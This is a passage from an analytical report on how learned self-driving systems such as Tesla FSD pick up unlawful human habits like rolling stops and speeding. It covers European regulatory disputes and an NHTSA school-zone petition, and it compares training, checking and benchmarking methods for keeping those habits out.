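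The second method could bring back rolling stops without anyone choosing them. In the InTrans data, drivers who sped toward an all-way stop were also more likely to pass the sign without slowing properly. At that odds ratio, if 30 percent of the other drivers did this, about 44 percent of the fast ones would. A network trained on the fast group would copy both habits, even if the menu described the profile only by its speed and lane changes.

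### The speed offset and the traffic adjustment

Tesla does not offer these profiles in Europe. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that European cars have two other functions that can make them exceed the speed limit, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed.

When the Dutch authority approved the system, drivers could set a speed offset of up to 50 percent above the detected limit, which allowed 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), explained that the offset differs from cruise control because it only raises the maximum speed, and the car continues to adapt to the situation rather than simply holding the higher speed. On Finnish motorways, the car could not exceed 120 km/h, whatever the offset.

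With Contextual Max Speed, the software raises its own maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the detected limit, without relying on a number from the driver. Traficom described the feature as a response to an uncertain or inaccurate detected limit. Tesla described it more broadly when it asked European regulators for an exemption, writing that in certain cases the system would drive at "the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions".

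Setting the car's maximum speed based on the vehicles around it can reproduce a human habit that is missing from the training data. Even if Tesla trained the network only on drivers who kept to the limit, the car could still speed on a road where everyone else was speeding.

According to Traficom, Tesla gave regulators two reasons for keeping the offset: the car might misread the limit and drive too slowly, and a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom accepted that the offset gives drivers flexibility in such situations but noted that it also lets them speed intentionally. Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at the agency, said that speeding is very common in Finland and that regulators had to expect it to be common with this system too.

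Traficom also pointed out that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it was not trained on. Very high speed offsets could create such situations. If Tesla's recordings resemble Waymo's, in which drivers rarely exceeded the limit by more than about 25 percent, a network driving 40 or 50 percent over the limit has few human examples to follow.

### Tesla's comparison with nearby traffic

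Tesla supported its request for the traffic adjustment with an analysis of 708 randomly selected driving samples from its European engineering fleet. In every sample, the software had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was already exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was traveling ahead of or behind it in the same direction.

Tesla left out samples in which the car or the median nearby vehicle was moving slower than 25 km/h. In 668 of the remaining 680 samples, or 98 percent, the car drove at or below the median speed of the traffic around it. In the other 12, it drove slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle. Tesla concluded that the function does not introduce "excessive speeding behaviour".

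The analysis measures how closely the car's speed matches other drivers' speeds, regardless of the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and three nearby cars are doing 58, 60 and 64. An FSD car doing 60 matches the median and passes Tesla's test while exceeding the limit by 10 km/h. If the other cars speed up to 70, 72 and 75, the FSD car can do 72 and still pass. As in imitation learning, agreement with drivers is only a proxy, but Tesla used it here as evidence of safety.

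The samples also can't show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla selected only moments when the car was over the detected limit. Tesla didn't publish how far over the limit the car was, and a median of 2 km/h over would be a very different result from a median of 20 km/h.

Some of the agreement results from how cars move in traffic. A car that stays behind another vehicle cannot drive faster than it for long. If that vehicle is the only one nearby, its speed is also the median, so the car passes the test just by following it. Tesla did not report how many vehicles each sample contained or how many of the cars were following another.

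Matching the speed of traffic reduces overtaking, but the analysis has no data on crashes, near-crashes or stopping distances, or on whether pedestrians or cyclists were present. It also doesn't show how customers use the speed offset, because the samples came from Tesla's engineering fleet and concerned the automatic adjustment.

Tesla responds to the charge of speeding by saying that the detected limit is sometimes wrong. If the car reads 30 km/h on a road where the limit is 50 and traffic is moving at 48, driving at 47 is legal even though it is 17 km/h over the detected limit. A car that kept to 30 would hold up the traffic behind it.

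According to a September 2026 headline on Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), a Belgian safety group found that Tesla's system "often misreads speed limits". In Tesla's route tests, safety drivers took over in 68 of 3,539 encounters with digital speed signs, and 33 of those takeovers came from one block of 248 daytime tests. Tesla's table does not give the reasons, so some of the takeovers may have had nothing to do with misreading the sign.

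However, Tesla's analysis does not distinguish a car that corrects a misread speed limit from one that joins other drivers in breaking a correctly read limit, because both produce the same result. To tell them apart, Tesla would have to compare each sample with the legal limit at that place, for example from a road authority's records, and it published no such comparison.

The analysis also misses errors where the car reads the speed limit as higher than it is. If the car reads 80 km/h where the limit is 50, it can drive at 75 without exceeding the detected limit. Tesla's selection rules then exclude the moment from the samples, even though the car is 25 km/h over the legal limit.

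### The Dutch approval and the objections to it

RDW approved FSD on April 10, 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the agency carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven in Europe. The agency also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with the approved system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

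That distance is too short to reveal much about deaths. At five deaths per billion kilometers, roughly the rate on western European roads, ordinary drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths over 24 million kilometers. RDW also did not publish how much of the distance the cars drove above the speed limit.

The approval was provisional and applied only in the Netherlands, although other countries could recognize it. For EU-wide approval, Tesla needs a favorable vote from national representatives in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must vote in favor. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals based on it also end, according to the Danish road authority, cited by Claims Journal.

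The Swedish Transport Administration objected within three weeks. In a letter dated April 30, it asked the committee to vote against the system unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits. It wrote that letting automated systems speed systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, represents Sweden on the committee and was still deciding its position in June.

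Other countries gave more weight to the driver's responsibility. An Estonian official said that speeding remained a concern but that Estonia had approved FSD because the driver is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority said that drivers must obey the speed limit when using the system. InsideEVs reported that Tesla takes the same position on the offset.

The argument that the driver is responsible for speeding works better for the offset than for the traffic adjustment. A driver who enters a 20 percent offset has asked the car to speed, much like someone who sets cruise control too high. With the traffic adjustment, the software decides to go faster, and the driver has to notice and correct it. Holding the driver responsible also does little to reduce the danger if the setting makes speeding easier for many drivers.

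In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked the Commission and member states to reject both functions. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC argued that the offset itself was unlawful.

### Germany's conditions and the lower maximum

Herger (2026) reported in October, in *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon*, that Germany's transport ministry had settled for a smaller offset, agreeing to let drivers set the speed up to 10 percent above the limit. The ministry also required a new name that would not lead owners to think the car could drive itself, and Tesla proposed "Tesla Assisted Driving". The minister, Steffen Bilger, promised to work for approval throughout Europe on that basis.

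On November 3, RDW approved changes that matched these terms, cutting the maximum offset from 50 to 10 percent. Tesla had requested the changes itself, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the offset now returns to zero each time the car starts and that other speed-related functions are off by default. These presumably include the traffic adjustment. Tesla is sending the changes over the air to cars with its newer HW4 computer.

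The reset may affect behavior as much as the lower maximum. Previously, a driver could set an offset once and leave it. Now the car keeps to the detected limit on each trip unless the driver chooses a higher speed.

The cut also weakens the argument that drivers need the offset to correct misread limits. The table shows the offset a car would need to reach the legal limit after different misreadings.

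| Limit the car detects | Legal limit | Offset needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 67% |
| 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 60% |
| 80 km/h | 100 km/h | 25% |
| 110 km/h | 120 km/h | 9% |

A 10 percent offset corrects only the last of these errors. Even the old maximum of 50 percent could not fully correct the first two, which would slow the car most relative to traffic. A driver can still press the accelerator when the car misreads a sign. The remaining offset is therefore mainly useful for driving slightly over a correctly read limit, such as 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

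RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system drives and left the original approval in place. The compromise met Germany's conditions but not the Swedish Transport Administration's demand to remove the ability to speed altogether.

### The vote in the EU committee

The committee had not voted by December 5, 2026. It had planned to discuss the system earlier, but a Commission spokesperson said on November 25 that the meeting would take place on December 15, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). A vote was possible at that meeting, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

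Support had grown since the summer. By early November, ten member states had approved the system individually, and Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, had promised support for EU-wide approval after speaking to Musk. Finland recognized the Dutch approval on November 10, as EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reported. France had earlier raised doubts about the speed function, but Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on December 4 that France would vote in favor.

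Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 percent of the EU's population, so Tesla still needs votes from many smaller countries. A country that has recognized the Dutch approval may not vote for EU-wide approval, and Estonia had not decided how to vote when it approved the system. The Commission also wanted further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

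If the Commission authorizes the exemption, it must then adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which every manufacturer could use what the exemption covers, including permission for cars to follow traffic past a detected speed limit.

### Robotaxis in school zones

A petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver to choose a profile, exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA received the petition on September 23, 2026, and opened a review on October 9. The review covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles from the 2026 model year. NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries.

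The agency has not confirmed the allegation. According to Claims Journal, it is deciding whether to grant the petition and open a full investigation. Some of Tesla's robotaxis carry human safety monitors, but the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals.

The driver's responsibility, which Estonia and Denmark relied on, is no defense for a robotaxi, because a passenger in the back has not agreed to supervise the car. If a robotaxi speeds past a school because of a speed margin in its software, Tesla chose that margin, so the case is more like the rolling-stop rule than an owner's choice of the Mad Max profile.

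The software might also have missed the sign or copied drivers who ignore the lower school-zone limit. Many school-zone limits apply only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so a car that reads the ordinary limit correctly can still be speeding if it fails to recognize that the school zone is active.

Video of a car passing a sign too fast cannot show which of these causes was responsible. Investigators would need the speed limit the software detected, the maximum speed it set and the speed of the surrounding traffic. If the software detected the school-zone limit but set a higher maximum, they could rule out a missed sign and ask Tesla whether the extra speed came from a programmed margin, the traffic adjustment or the network's training.

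## Methods for keeping unlawful habits out of a learned driver

Developers can change which recordings a network learns from, penalize unlawful driving during training, or check each planned path before the car follows it. All three methods need an automated way to tell a full stop from a rolling one, because nobody can review millions of clips by hand.

### A stop-sign rule as a formula

Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. To check the first part, a program needs the car's position and speed over time. Let x(t) be the distance in meters from the front of the car to the line at time t, let v(t) be the car's speed, and let T be the moment the front of the car reaches the line. The car has made a full stop if

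∃ t ≤ T such that v(t) ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x(t) ≤ D

The car must come practically to a stop close to the line before crossing it. Engineers have to choose ε, the highest speed that counts as stopped, and D, the greatest distance from the line at which a stop counts.

Speed measurements contain small errors, so ε might be 0.1 meters per second. If engineers set it to 2.5 meters per second, the maximum speed of Tesla's recalled rolling-stop function, all of that function's rolling stops would count as full stops. If D is 10 meters, a driver who waits behind another car and then follows it through the intersection passes the test without stopping at the line, but if D is half a meter, a driver who stops one meter short fails.

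Researchers often write traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left" as examples. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, each rule has a premise about the situation and a conclusion about what the car must do, and exceptions go into the premise.

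A small mistake in translating a traffic rule into logic can permit rolling stops again. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) informally paraphrases Rule 171 as a duty to stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. In standard temporal logic, "A until B" is already true if B holds at the start. At an empty intersection, the safe gap is there before the car arrives, so a word-for-word translation of the paraphrase would let the car roll through unless the stop is a separate requirement.

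The opposite mistake makes the car stop too often. Suppose a rule says that whenever the car is just short of the line, it must stop before crossing. If the car stops half a meter short and starts moving again, it is still just short of the line, so the rule requires another stop.

A correct formula for the stop still leaves out whether the driver can see the crossing road. Suppose a hedge limits the view from the line to 15 meters, and the car needs four seconds to pull out and clear the nearest lane. A vehicle on the crossing road at 30 mph covers about 54 meters in that time. A car that stops at the line and then drives straight out satisfies the formula but may be hit by a vehicle the hedge had hidden.

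A careful driver would stop at the line, creep forward until the road is visible, and perhaps stop again. A driver who stops only after creeping forward has a better view but fails the test. Most of the drivers who stopped at the Minnesota intersection with the set-back line would have failed this way. To add the safe gap to the formula, engineers must decide how far the car has to see, how fast hidden traffic may be moving, and how long the car needs to clear the road.

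### Choosing and weighting the examples

A developer can first act when choosing which recordings to train on. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested one kind of selection at Waymo, using over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A separate model estimated how likely each ten-second clip was to lead to a collision or near miss if Waymo's planner drove it. In the hardest 1 percent of test scenes, an imitation policy trained on all the clips crashed or left the road 9.74 percent of the time. Training on only the hardest 10 percent of clips cut this to 5.79 percent, but training on the hardest 1 percent gave 7.66 percent, probably because too few examples remained.

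Selecting clips for difficulty does little to remove rolling stops, because a driver who rolls through a difficult intersection without a collision still becomes an example to copy. The developer has to select for lawfulness instead, for instance by discarding every clip that fails the stop-sign formula. Every driver in the remaining clips stops at stop signs, so the imitation loss is lowest when the network always stops at them too.

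Removing rolling stops from the training data requires an accurate filter, especially if the habit is common. Suppose the filter keeps every full stop but misses 5 percent of the rolling stops. If one driver in five stops fully, filtering 1,000 clips leaves 200 full stops and 40 rolling stops, so 17 percent of the remaining examples are rolling stops. If only 0.5 percent of drivers stop fully, the same filter leaves 5 full stops and about 50 rolling stops, and the network still learns mostly to roll.

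Reweighting keeps all the clips but makes the lawful ones count for more. The worked example required a weight of 19,701 to reach 99 percent full stops. Because there are so few full stops, the network may also learn accidental features of those clips, such as a particular street. Adding new lawful examples avoids both problems if the developer can produce enough of them.

*TrafficSignBench* retrained an imitation-based planner on new examples and gave more weight to the moments when a sign mattered. To produce the examples, the researchers modified eight simulated planners to obey traffic signs and ran all eight in 23,200 training scenarios. They kept only runs that reached the destination without breaking the rule being tested, then chose up to two per scenario for speed and comfort, which left 36,828 runs. In 5,800 test scenarios, the share of runs that both obeyed the sign and reached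 the destination rose from 5.9 to 72.3 percent, averaged across scenario types.

The team also gave the planner new inputs describing the signs, so its low starting score partly reflects missing information. When the researchers hid the signs' identity from the retrained planner in a subset of the tests, its score fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent. The planner had therefore learned to respond to the signs rather than simply becoming more cautious. However, the planner received perfect information about the signs, while a real car has to recognize them on camera.

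In most of its remaining failures, the retrained planner obeyed the sign but never reached its destination. This happened in 24.7 percent of runs, while the planner violated the sign in only 3.4 percent.

### Rule-based scores during training

A developer can also keep the ordinary recordings and add a second training signal. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) grouped 700,000 recorded paths into 8,192 typical ones. For every training scene, a program simulated each typical path and scored it for collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress and other criteria. The network learned to predict these scores from camera and lidar data, while also learning which paths resembled the human driver's.

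On the original NAVSIM benchmark, the system scored 86.5 out of 100, compared with 80.9 for a planner that used the same number of paths but learned only by imitation. It stayed on the drivable area in 96.0 percent of scenes, up from 89.1 percent. Some of the improvement came from tuning how much weight each predicted score had when the system chose a path. The best settings weighted imitation at 0.01 to 0.1 and the other scores at 0.1 to 10.

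This method corrects only the behavior that the scores measure, and none of the scores in *Hydra-MDP* covered stop signs. Suppose that at an empty stop sign, the network rates rolling as four times as human-like as stopping, and that stopping lowers the progress score from 1 to 0.8. In the formula that *Hydra-MDP* uses to choose a path, rolling then gains at most 0.14 points over stopping from imitation and at most 0.87 from progress, so the system rolls through the stop sign.

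Now suppose the developer adds a stop-sign score with a weight of 1, and the network predicts a 99 percent chance of passing for the stopping path and 1 percent for the rolling path. This favors stopping by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 points, which outweighs the other two scores. A single rule can therefore override a habit that most drivers share. But if the network fails to detect the sign, it will predict that both paths pass, and the new score will make no difference.

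Dagda and colleagues put rules directly into the training objective. Their imitation-trained policy, which had passed 92.9 percent of checks against selected parts of the Highway Code, tried four actions for each recorded image. A program projected the car's motion a short time ahead and checked each action against the rules that applied. The reward was

R = (1/n) × Σ s + 0.05 × (share of rules satisfied) − (distance from the demonstrator's action)²

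Here n is the number of rules that apply, and s is +1 for each rule the action satisfies and −1 for each one it breaks. Training made actions with higher rewards more likely.

The last term still pulls the policy toward the demonstrator. If only one rule applies, obeying it raises the reward by 2.05, which is more than the largest possible penalty for a difference in throttle, 1. If three rules apply, obeying one of them adds only 0.68, so the penalty for differing from a demonstrator who breaks that rule at nearly full throttle could exceed the gain.

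The best version passed 97.6 percent of checks on about 3,600 test images. It passed every check on pedestrian priority, which the original policy had always failed, and the pass rate for speed on icy roads rose from 43.6 to 100 percent. The pass rate for keeping a safe following distance rose by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, perhaps because that distance depends on what other vehicles do next.

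The same kind of automatic checker supplied both the training rewards and the test results. If it mistook a wet road for an icy one, the policy would learn to drive too slowly there, and the test would count this as success. The researchers also evaluated the policy's predicted actions on recorded images without letting it drive, so the results do not show whether it would complete a trip.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation

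In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. The policy therefore experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, which recordings of good drivers seldom contain. Lu and colleagues combined this with imitation by maximizing

(expected total reward) + λ × (average log-probability of the recorded actions)

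The number λ sets how much imitation counts. The reward penalized the car for coming within a meter of another vehicle or too close to the edge of the road. The table compares policies trained on the hardest 10 percent of clips. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Progress |
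|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method failed less than half as often as imitation in the hardest scenes, but its cars covered about a tenth less distance. In a further test, a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly increasing failures.

The combination would probably not eliminate rolling stops. At an empty intersection, neither a full nor a rolling stop brings the car near another vehicle or the road edge, so both earn the same safety reward, and the imitation term favors what most drivers did. The researchers acknowledge that the policy learned traffic rules only through imitation and that this caused some of its failures.

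In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human recordings. The policy earned reward only for completing its route. Lesser violations such as speeding reduced the reward for the stretch of road where they occurred, while a collision or running a red light ended the drive. Training for 300 million simulated steps instead of 10 million, and processing more steps at once, raised the policy's score on a difficult set of routes from 31 to 64 out of 100. The score combines distance completed with penalties for violations.

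Yet *TrafficSignBench* tested the same planner on signs and found that, although it reached its destination most often, it did so while obeying the signs in only 2.9 percent of cases, the lowest score of any standard planner. Training on rewards does not teach a policy to obey signs that do not affect those rewards.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other. The map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers did not penalize the policies for failing to stop at either.

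The researchers then tested the policies in another simulator and watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 percent, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24 percent, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, before or after the sign. In the other 14 percent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Without training on any recordings of human driving, the policies had learned to roll through empty intersections because stopping took time and earned no reward. Removing human habits from the training data is therefore not enough if the reward favors the same behavior.

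A penalty can also fail if its definition has gaps. Sisask and colleagues penalized crossing a red-light line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. Most of the others happened because the two simulators defined the violation differently for a car already past the line when the light changed.

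Policies trained by self-play may also depend on other drivers behaving like copies of themselves. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), such a policy almost never caused a collision among its copies but did worse among cars running a different program, even after very long training. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely on rewards may fail to coordinate safely with people, and adds a reward for human-like driving. This added reward could improve coordination at an all-way stop, but it could also reintroduce rolling stops unless a separate penalty for them outweighs it.

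### Checking the plan before the car follows it

As a last safeguard, a separate program can check the network's proposed path against the rules and replace it if necessary, for example by braking at a stop line. This brings back a hand-written rule, but engineers do not have to write the rest of the driving behavior by hand.

*TrafficSignBench* tested eight planners with added code that, roughly speaking, restricted what each planner could do near a sign without changing the planner itself. The restrictions raised the *CaRL* planner's score on the combined measure of obeying the sign and reaching the destination from 2.9 to 80.0 percent. Across the eight planners, the cars obeyed the sign in 94 to 98 percent of runs, but did so and reached the destination in only 64 to 80 percent. Such restrictions can stop a car from taking a forbidden turn without giving the planner a good alternative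 route.

The added code had exact data on which sign applied. In a real car, a checker that uses the same camera system as the network will usually miss the signs the network misses. It would be most useful against a copied habit, where the car detects the sign but plans to roll past it.

The checker also has to act early enough for the car to stop. A car traveling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 mph, that is about 30 meters for gentle braking at 3 meters per second squared and 13 meters for hard braking at 7. If the checker first looks for a violation 10 meters before the line, it cannot stop a car at that speed in time with either braking rate.

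*Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (2024) describes a program that works backward from the rules to calculate, before vehicles enter an intersection, whether each one still has a path that satisfies all of them. At a stop sign, a car would have to start braking before the last point from which it can stop at the line. The calculation relies on assumptions about braking and other traffic, so an icy road or an unexpected pedestrian can make it wrong.

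### Benchmarks that excuse human violations

Developers use benchmarks to decide which version of a system is better, so a lenient benchmark can bring back a habit that training had removed. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM's rule of excusing violations that the human driver also committed. For each test m, the adjusted result is

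m̃ = 1 if the human scored 0, and m̃ = m otherwise

Cao and colleagues wanted to excuse both sensible violations, such as passing an obstacle, and apparent violations caused by errors in the labels. The rule was still in use in November 2026, when *CodeWAM* (2026) described it in its scoring method.

The adjustment can change a score substantially. NAVSIM multiplies the results for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights by an average of the remaining tests. Suppose that average is 0.9 and the software runs a red light but passes the collision, drivable area and direction tests. Its score is 0 if the human driver stopped at the light and 0.9 if the human also ran it.

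The benchmark has no stop-sign test, so it does not penalize rolling stops, and a full stop may lower the score for progress. If the organizers added such a test with the same adjustment, the software would not be penalized wherever the human had rolled through. In the Nebraska and Iowa recordings, drivers did so in about four of five passes when the road was clear, so the test would mostly measure whether software stops when people already do.

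A numerical error has shown how much the adjustment can distort the results. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that with certain software libraries, NAVSIM could calculate that a car had ended up kilometers off the road. The same error made the human drivers in the recordings appear to fail almost everywhere, so the benchmark did not penalize the driving software's failures. A planner that drove straight ahead and ignored all other traffic scored 79.6, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0.

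When the researchers bypassed the faulty calculation, the human drivers scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. In a smaller test, repairing the fault restored a sensible ranking even with the adjustment on, so the fault was the direct cause of the bad ranking. The adjustment spread the fault's effects because it gave every driver a pass wherever the human had been wrongly failed.

The same rule also affected training, where it erased a difference between passing and failing paths in 10.9 percent of the scenes Guo and colleagues examined. They point out that declining to judge a path is different from marking it as correct. A benchmark could leave a test out of the score when the human failed it, and report those scenes separately so people can check whether the human had a good reason. The software would still not be penalized for copying a violation, but it would no longer get a pass for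 that test.

### Overcorrection

A system trained to avoid violations can become too cautious. It might stop at the line, start forward and then stop again even though the road is visibly clear, or brake for a sign that applies to another road. None of the experiments described here measured needless second stops, but several found related problems.

The version of Dagda and colleagues' policy that obeyed the most rules also braked the most. On straight sections, it braked 38.7 percent of the time and accelerated 4 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent and 10 percent for the two other rule-trained versions. Some of the extra braking was presumably necessary, since this version was also better at slowing for pedestrians. However, the reward contained no direct term for comfort or for finishing the trip, so it did little to discourage excessive braking.

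A badly designed reward can even encourage needless waiting. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced an older method that rewarded the car continually for standing still at a red light. Some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green, because it would soon turn red again and bring more reward. Many eventually stopped doing this but still approached green lights unusually slowly. Rewarding only route completion removes the incentive, because a waiting car receives no reward.

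A needless stop subjects passengers to extra braking and acceleration, and drivers behind may not expect it. In one simulated scene from Lu and colleagues, a policy trained only by reinforcement learning slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind. The example exaggerates the danger because the other car was replaying a recording and could not react. But a human driver following too closely might also fail to brake in time.

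A second stop can substantially reduce traffic flow at a busy intersection. Suppose each car spends six seconds at the front of the line, so that 600 cars an hour can leave. If every car makes a second stop that adds three seconds, the number falls to 400. If only one car in ten does so, it falls to about 571, which drivers might hardly notice unless they are behind one of those cars.

Needless stops also give drivers a reason to press the accelerator or take over, and a system trained to reduce these interventions may shorten its necessary stops too. A developer can guard against this by counting full stops, needless stops and completed trips separately. At a stop sign, the developer has to consider what the car could see before counting a stop as needless, because when a hedge blocks the view, a second stop at its edge may be the safest thing to do.

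## Whether an automated car should follow custom or the law

A developer who can make a car stop fully at every stop sign still has to decide whether it should, since most drivers roll through when the road is clear. Tesla's recalled function followed this custom, while other companies have promised to follow the law, sometimes with narrow exceptions.

### The case for custom

Templeton argued that a rolling stop at a deserted intersection harms nobody. Many countries use yield signs or roundabouts where the United States uses stop signs. A driver at a yield sign slows down, looks, and stops only if someone else has the right of way, much as a careful driver does in a rolling stop. He pointed out that these countries have better safety records than the United States. He added that a car making a rolling stop would hit someone only if its perception failed completely, and that people using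 FSD Beta faced that danger everywhere they drove.

The comparison is good evidence that an intersection can be safe without full stops, but weaker evidence that a car can treat an American stop sign as a yield sign. Engineers may have chosen the stop sign because the view is poor, and countries differ in speeds, road design and driver training.

Another argument is that automated cars are safer among people if they behave as people expect. In *My Car Broke the Law*, a post for the Michigan Technology Law Review, Brown (2018) proposed writing down how and when automated vehicles may violate traffic law, with the permitted violations matching what drivers already do. For speeding, Brown cited a British police rule of thumb of 10 percent over the limit plus 2 mph, which comes to 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Brown thought settling such questions in advance would be more efficient than waiting for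 court rulings and making manufacturers redesign their products.

At a stop sign, a driver who expects the car ahead to roll through may run into it if it stops and waits. This is mainly an argument against long or hesitant stops, because a car that stops for half a second and then pulls away promptly would surprise few people. Matt Smith, a Tesla owner, complained to NBC News that the car sometimes stopped for five seconds and then crept forward, when a person would have felt comfortable rolling through at 5 mph.

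Strict obedience can also block the road. A car that never crosses a solid center line will wait behind a broken-down truck until someone moves it. Ingram and Kolodny report in *Tesla forces us to ask if cars should drive like humans* that even Waymo programmed its cars to break a traffic law, but only when it conflicts with another, for example by crossing a double yellow line to give a cyclist more room. The company said it does not program cars to speed just because other drivers find speeding familiar.

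### The case for the law

*Tesla Rolling Stops* (2022), which appeared soon after the recall, lists ten objections to the rolling stops. A commenter on Templeton's blog attributed one of the ten to Koopman. The list disputes that FSD Beta could tell when an intersection was clear, arguing that the software regularly started to drive into things it had already detected and displayed on the screen.

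Some later evidence suggests the same weakness in Tesla's learned system. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, who reviewed and annotated video from customers' cars. Two described clips in which FSD failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. Reuters did not see the clips, and labelers see only what Tesla assigns them, so their accounts cannot show how often this happens.

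*Tesla Rolling Stops* adds that a full stop gives the supervising driver time to check the intersection before the car enters it. It also distinguishes a person's decision to break a rule from a policy that keeps breaking it. A driver who rolls through a stop sign can take account of a nearby playground or an icy road, and bears the consequences of that choice. Picking a profile in a Tesla menu turned on rolling stops at every intersection that met Tesla's conditions, which the company disclosed in full only in the recall. *Tesla Rolling Stops* suggests that Tesla could instead have let the driver approve each rolling stop by tapping the accelerator as the car slowed.

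Templeton agreed that many users had not known the car could roll through stop signs, but said they had knowingly accepted experimental software that did far more dangerous things by accident. His point about the relative size of the risks is fair, but the users' consent did not cover the people crossing the road.

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, told NBC News that Tesla was deliberately violating the letter of the law in a way "completely corrosive of the trust" it wanted from the public. Koopman asked in the same story why a company that had promised perfect drivers was teaching them bad human habits. The Swedish Transport Administration similarly objected to FSD's speed settings, saying that systematic speeding by software undermines the law.

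Nobody has measured whether people stop less often after watching automated cars roll through stop signs. Gilbey's observations of drivers copying each other in New Zealand make this plausible. If automated cars influenced drivers in the same way, those that rolled through stop signs would spread the habit, but cars that stopped fully would do little to reduce it.

The two sides are closer on how to change the rules. Brown wanted tolerated violations written into law, and *Tesla Rolling Stops* accepts that regulations may need revising but objects to a company deciding alone which ones to ignore. If rolling stops are safe at some intersections, a state can replace the stop signs there with yield signs so that both people and software can roll through legally.

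### The risk across a fleet

An intersection that looks empty to the car is not always empty, and even a very rare mistake adds up across many cars. Suppose each of the 53,822 recalled cars meets five all-way stops a day and judges each one to be clear, and that one such judgment in a million misses a person. The number of people missed in a year is

53,822 × 5 × 365 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 98

Every input except the number of cars is an assumption. The one-in-a-million figure combines the chance that a person is there with the chance that the car fails to detect them. If someone is near the car's path at one intersection in a hundred, the figure implies that the car fails to detect one such person in 10,000.

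At this rate, a single owner would experience the mistake about once in 548 years, so an owner who has rolled through stop signs for years without trouble has learned very little about whether the risk is acceptable. If all of the roughly 2.9 million cars in NHTSA's 2025 investigation had the function and used it this often, they would make the mistake about 5,300 times a year.

Most of these encounters would probably not end in a collision, because the person might be out of the car's path or the driver might brake. A full stop would not prevent every collision, because a car that has not detected someone can stop at the line and then drive into them. If full stops prevented half of the 98 encounters, the rolling stop would be responsible for 49 of them.

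The same number of human drivers with the same error rate would also miss 98 people, so the total alone is no reason to hold software to a stricter rule. But cars running the same software share its weaknesses. If the software tends to miss wheelchair users, for example, every car in the fleet will tend to miss them, whereas an attentive human driver may follow an inattentive one. A shared fault is also easier to correct, as when Tesla removed the rolling stop from the whole fleet with one update.

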